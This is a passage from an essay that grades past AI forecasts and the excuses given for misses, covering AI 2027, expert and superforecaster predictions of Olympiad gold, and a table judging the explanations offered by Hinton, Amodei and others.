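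The 65% comes from averaging across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but the group considers that a worse indicator because almost half of those predictions concern computing power.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% to project that AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027. Progress may have sped up, but the group had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation. These included the benchmark scores for mid-2025, when the coding score had risen only about a fifth as much as predicted. Dropping that low result would have raised the average even if nothing else had changed.

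*AI 2027* overestimated how much AI speeds up AI research, and this was one of its largest errors. The mistake was in its estimate of what AI could already do. AI Futures Project now thinks its figure for early 2025 was too high, and that the speed-up only reached the scenario's starting level by late 2025. The group explains that when the scenario came out, METR had not yet published its trial of AI coding tools, in which experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it. This is partly a good reason, since nobody could have cited an unpublished trial and readers can check the dates. But the group could have known that nobody had measured the speed-up properly, and could have allowed for a much lower value.

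Since August 2026, the group's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without slowdowns from causes such as government intervention. This new condition is harder to defend as an excuse for past misses. The group admits that its earlier supplementary material implied the opposite, and that its members had not agreed on the point. The condition can excuse a forecast made after it was announced, but not a scenario from April 2025. Even for later forecasts, the slowdown would have to be long enough to explain the miss. The pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026 lasted weeks, so they can't explain a delay of a year.

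The update also calls the forecast of public interest in AI the group's biggest predictive error, and raises the question of whether a different measure would have been better. The survey the group used may well be a poor measure. But the group would have had little reason to question the survey if it had shown the predicted rise, so the original miss should stay on the record.

*AI 2027* made predictions specific enough to grade, and its writers deserve credit for that and for publishing the results. It is too early to grade the central prediction, that AI would automate AI research and go far beyond human ability during 2027. A score of 75% on revenue, benchmarks and similar measures can't show whether that will happen, because in the scenario progress speeds up sharply once AI can do the research itself.

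### Panels that expected too little

Experts can also be too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters predicted AI's progress on three benchmarks and when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The experts' median forecast for the gold was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, but AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The Institute found in 2025 that experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred on these four questions, and superforecasters 9.7%.

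Experts had given gold by 2025 a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%. Their Brier scores on that event are therefore 0.84 and 0.95, both very poor, and the result favours the experts by 3.7 to one. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions would wrongly treat them as independent, since rapid progress in language models probably explains most of the results.

The superforecasters could say that an unlikely event happened. That is always possible, but by their own forecasts the chance of all four outcomes was at most 2.3%, the probability they gave the least likely one. They could also say that nobody in 2022 could have foreseen the reasoning models that arrived in 2024. Few people foresaw them in detail, but a forecaster could have known that new methods had repeatedly sped up AI progress, and could have given more weight to this happening again. Anyone who excuses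 the superforecasters for not foreseeing a new method should also excuse people who predicted too much progress because they didn't foresee an obstacle.

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Repeated misses in the same direction are better evidence of a mistaken method than of bad luck. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its writer's January forecast of how long the tasks AI can complete would become during 2026 already looked too conservative by early March.

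The same forecasters can overestimate AI on one measure and underestimate it on another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey by the AI Digest. The AI Futures Project reports that the survey's respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. The same people underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Raising all of their forecasts would therefore have made some of them less accurate.

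### The cases compared

The last column judges the explanation, not the forecaster, who may have been right about much else.

| Claim | Link that failed | Explanation | Was it a good reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: AI will do better than radiologists within five or perhaps ten years, so stop training them | From reading images to needing fewer radiologists; also reliability in other hospitals | He meant only image analysis, and only the timing was off | No. He added the restriction later and gave no new date. His 2026 account admits the errors |
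| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Spread beyond the keenest companies | It came true at Anthropic and some partners | No. He named no such group beforehand |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: AI already speeds up AI research considerably | The estimate of present ability | METR's trial had not come out | Partly. The trial was new, but the lack of good measurements was not |
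| *AI 2027*, April 2025: the pace of progress through 2026 | Mixed: benchmarks slower, revenue slightly faster | Forecasts assume the fastest feasible development | Not for the original scenario. It may be for forecasts since August 2026 |
| Superforecasters, 2022: a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | The expected growth in ability | An unlikely event happened, or nobody could have foreseen the new methods | Weak. Several results missed in the same direction, and experts gave higher chances |
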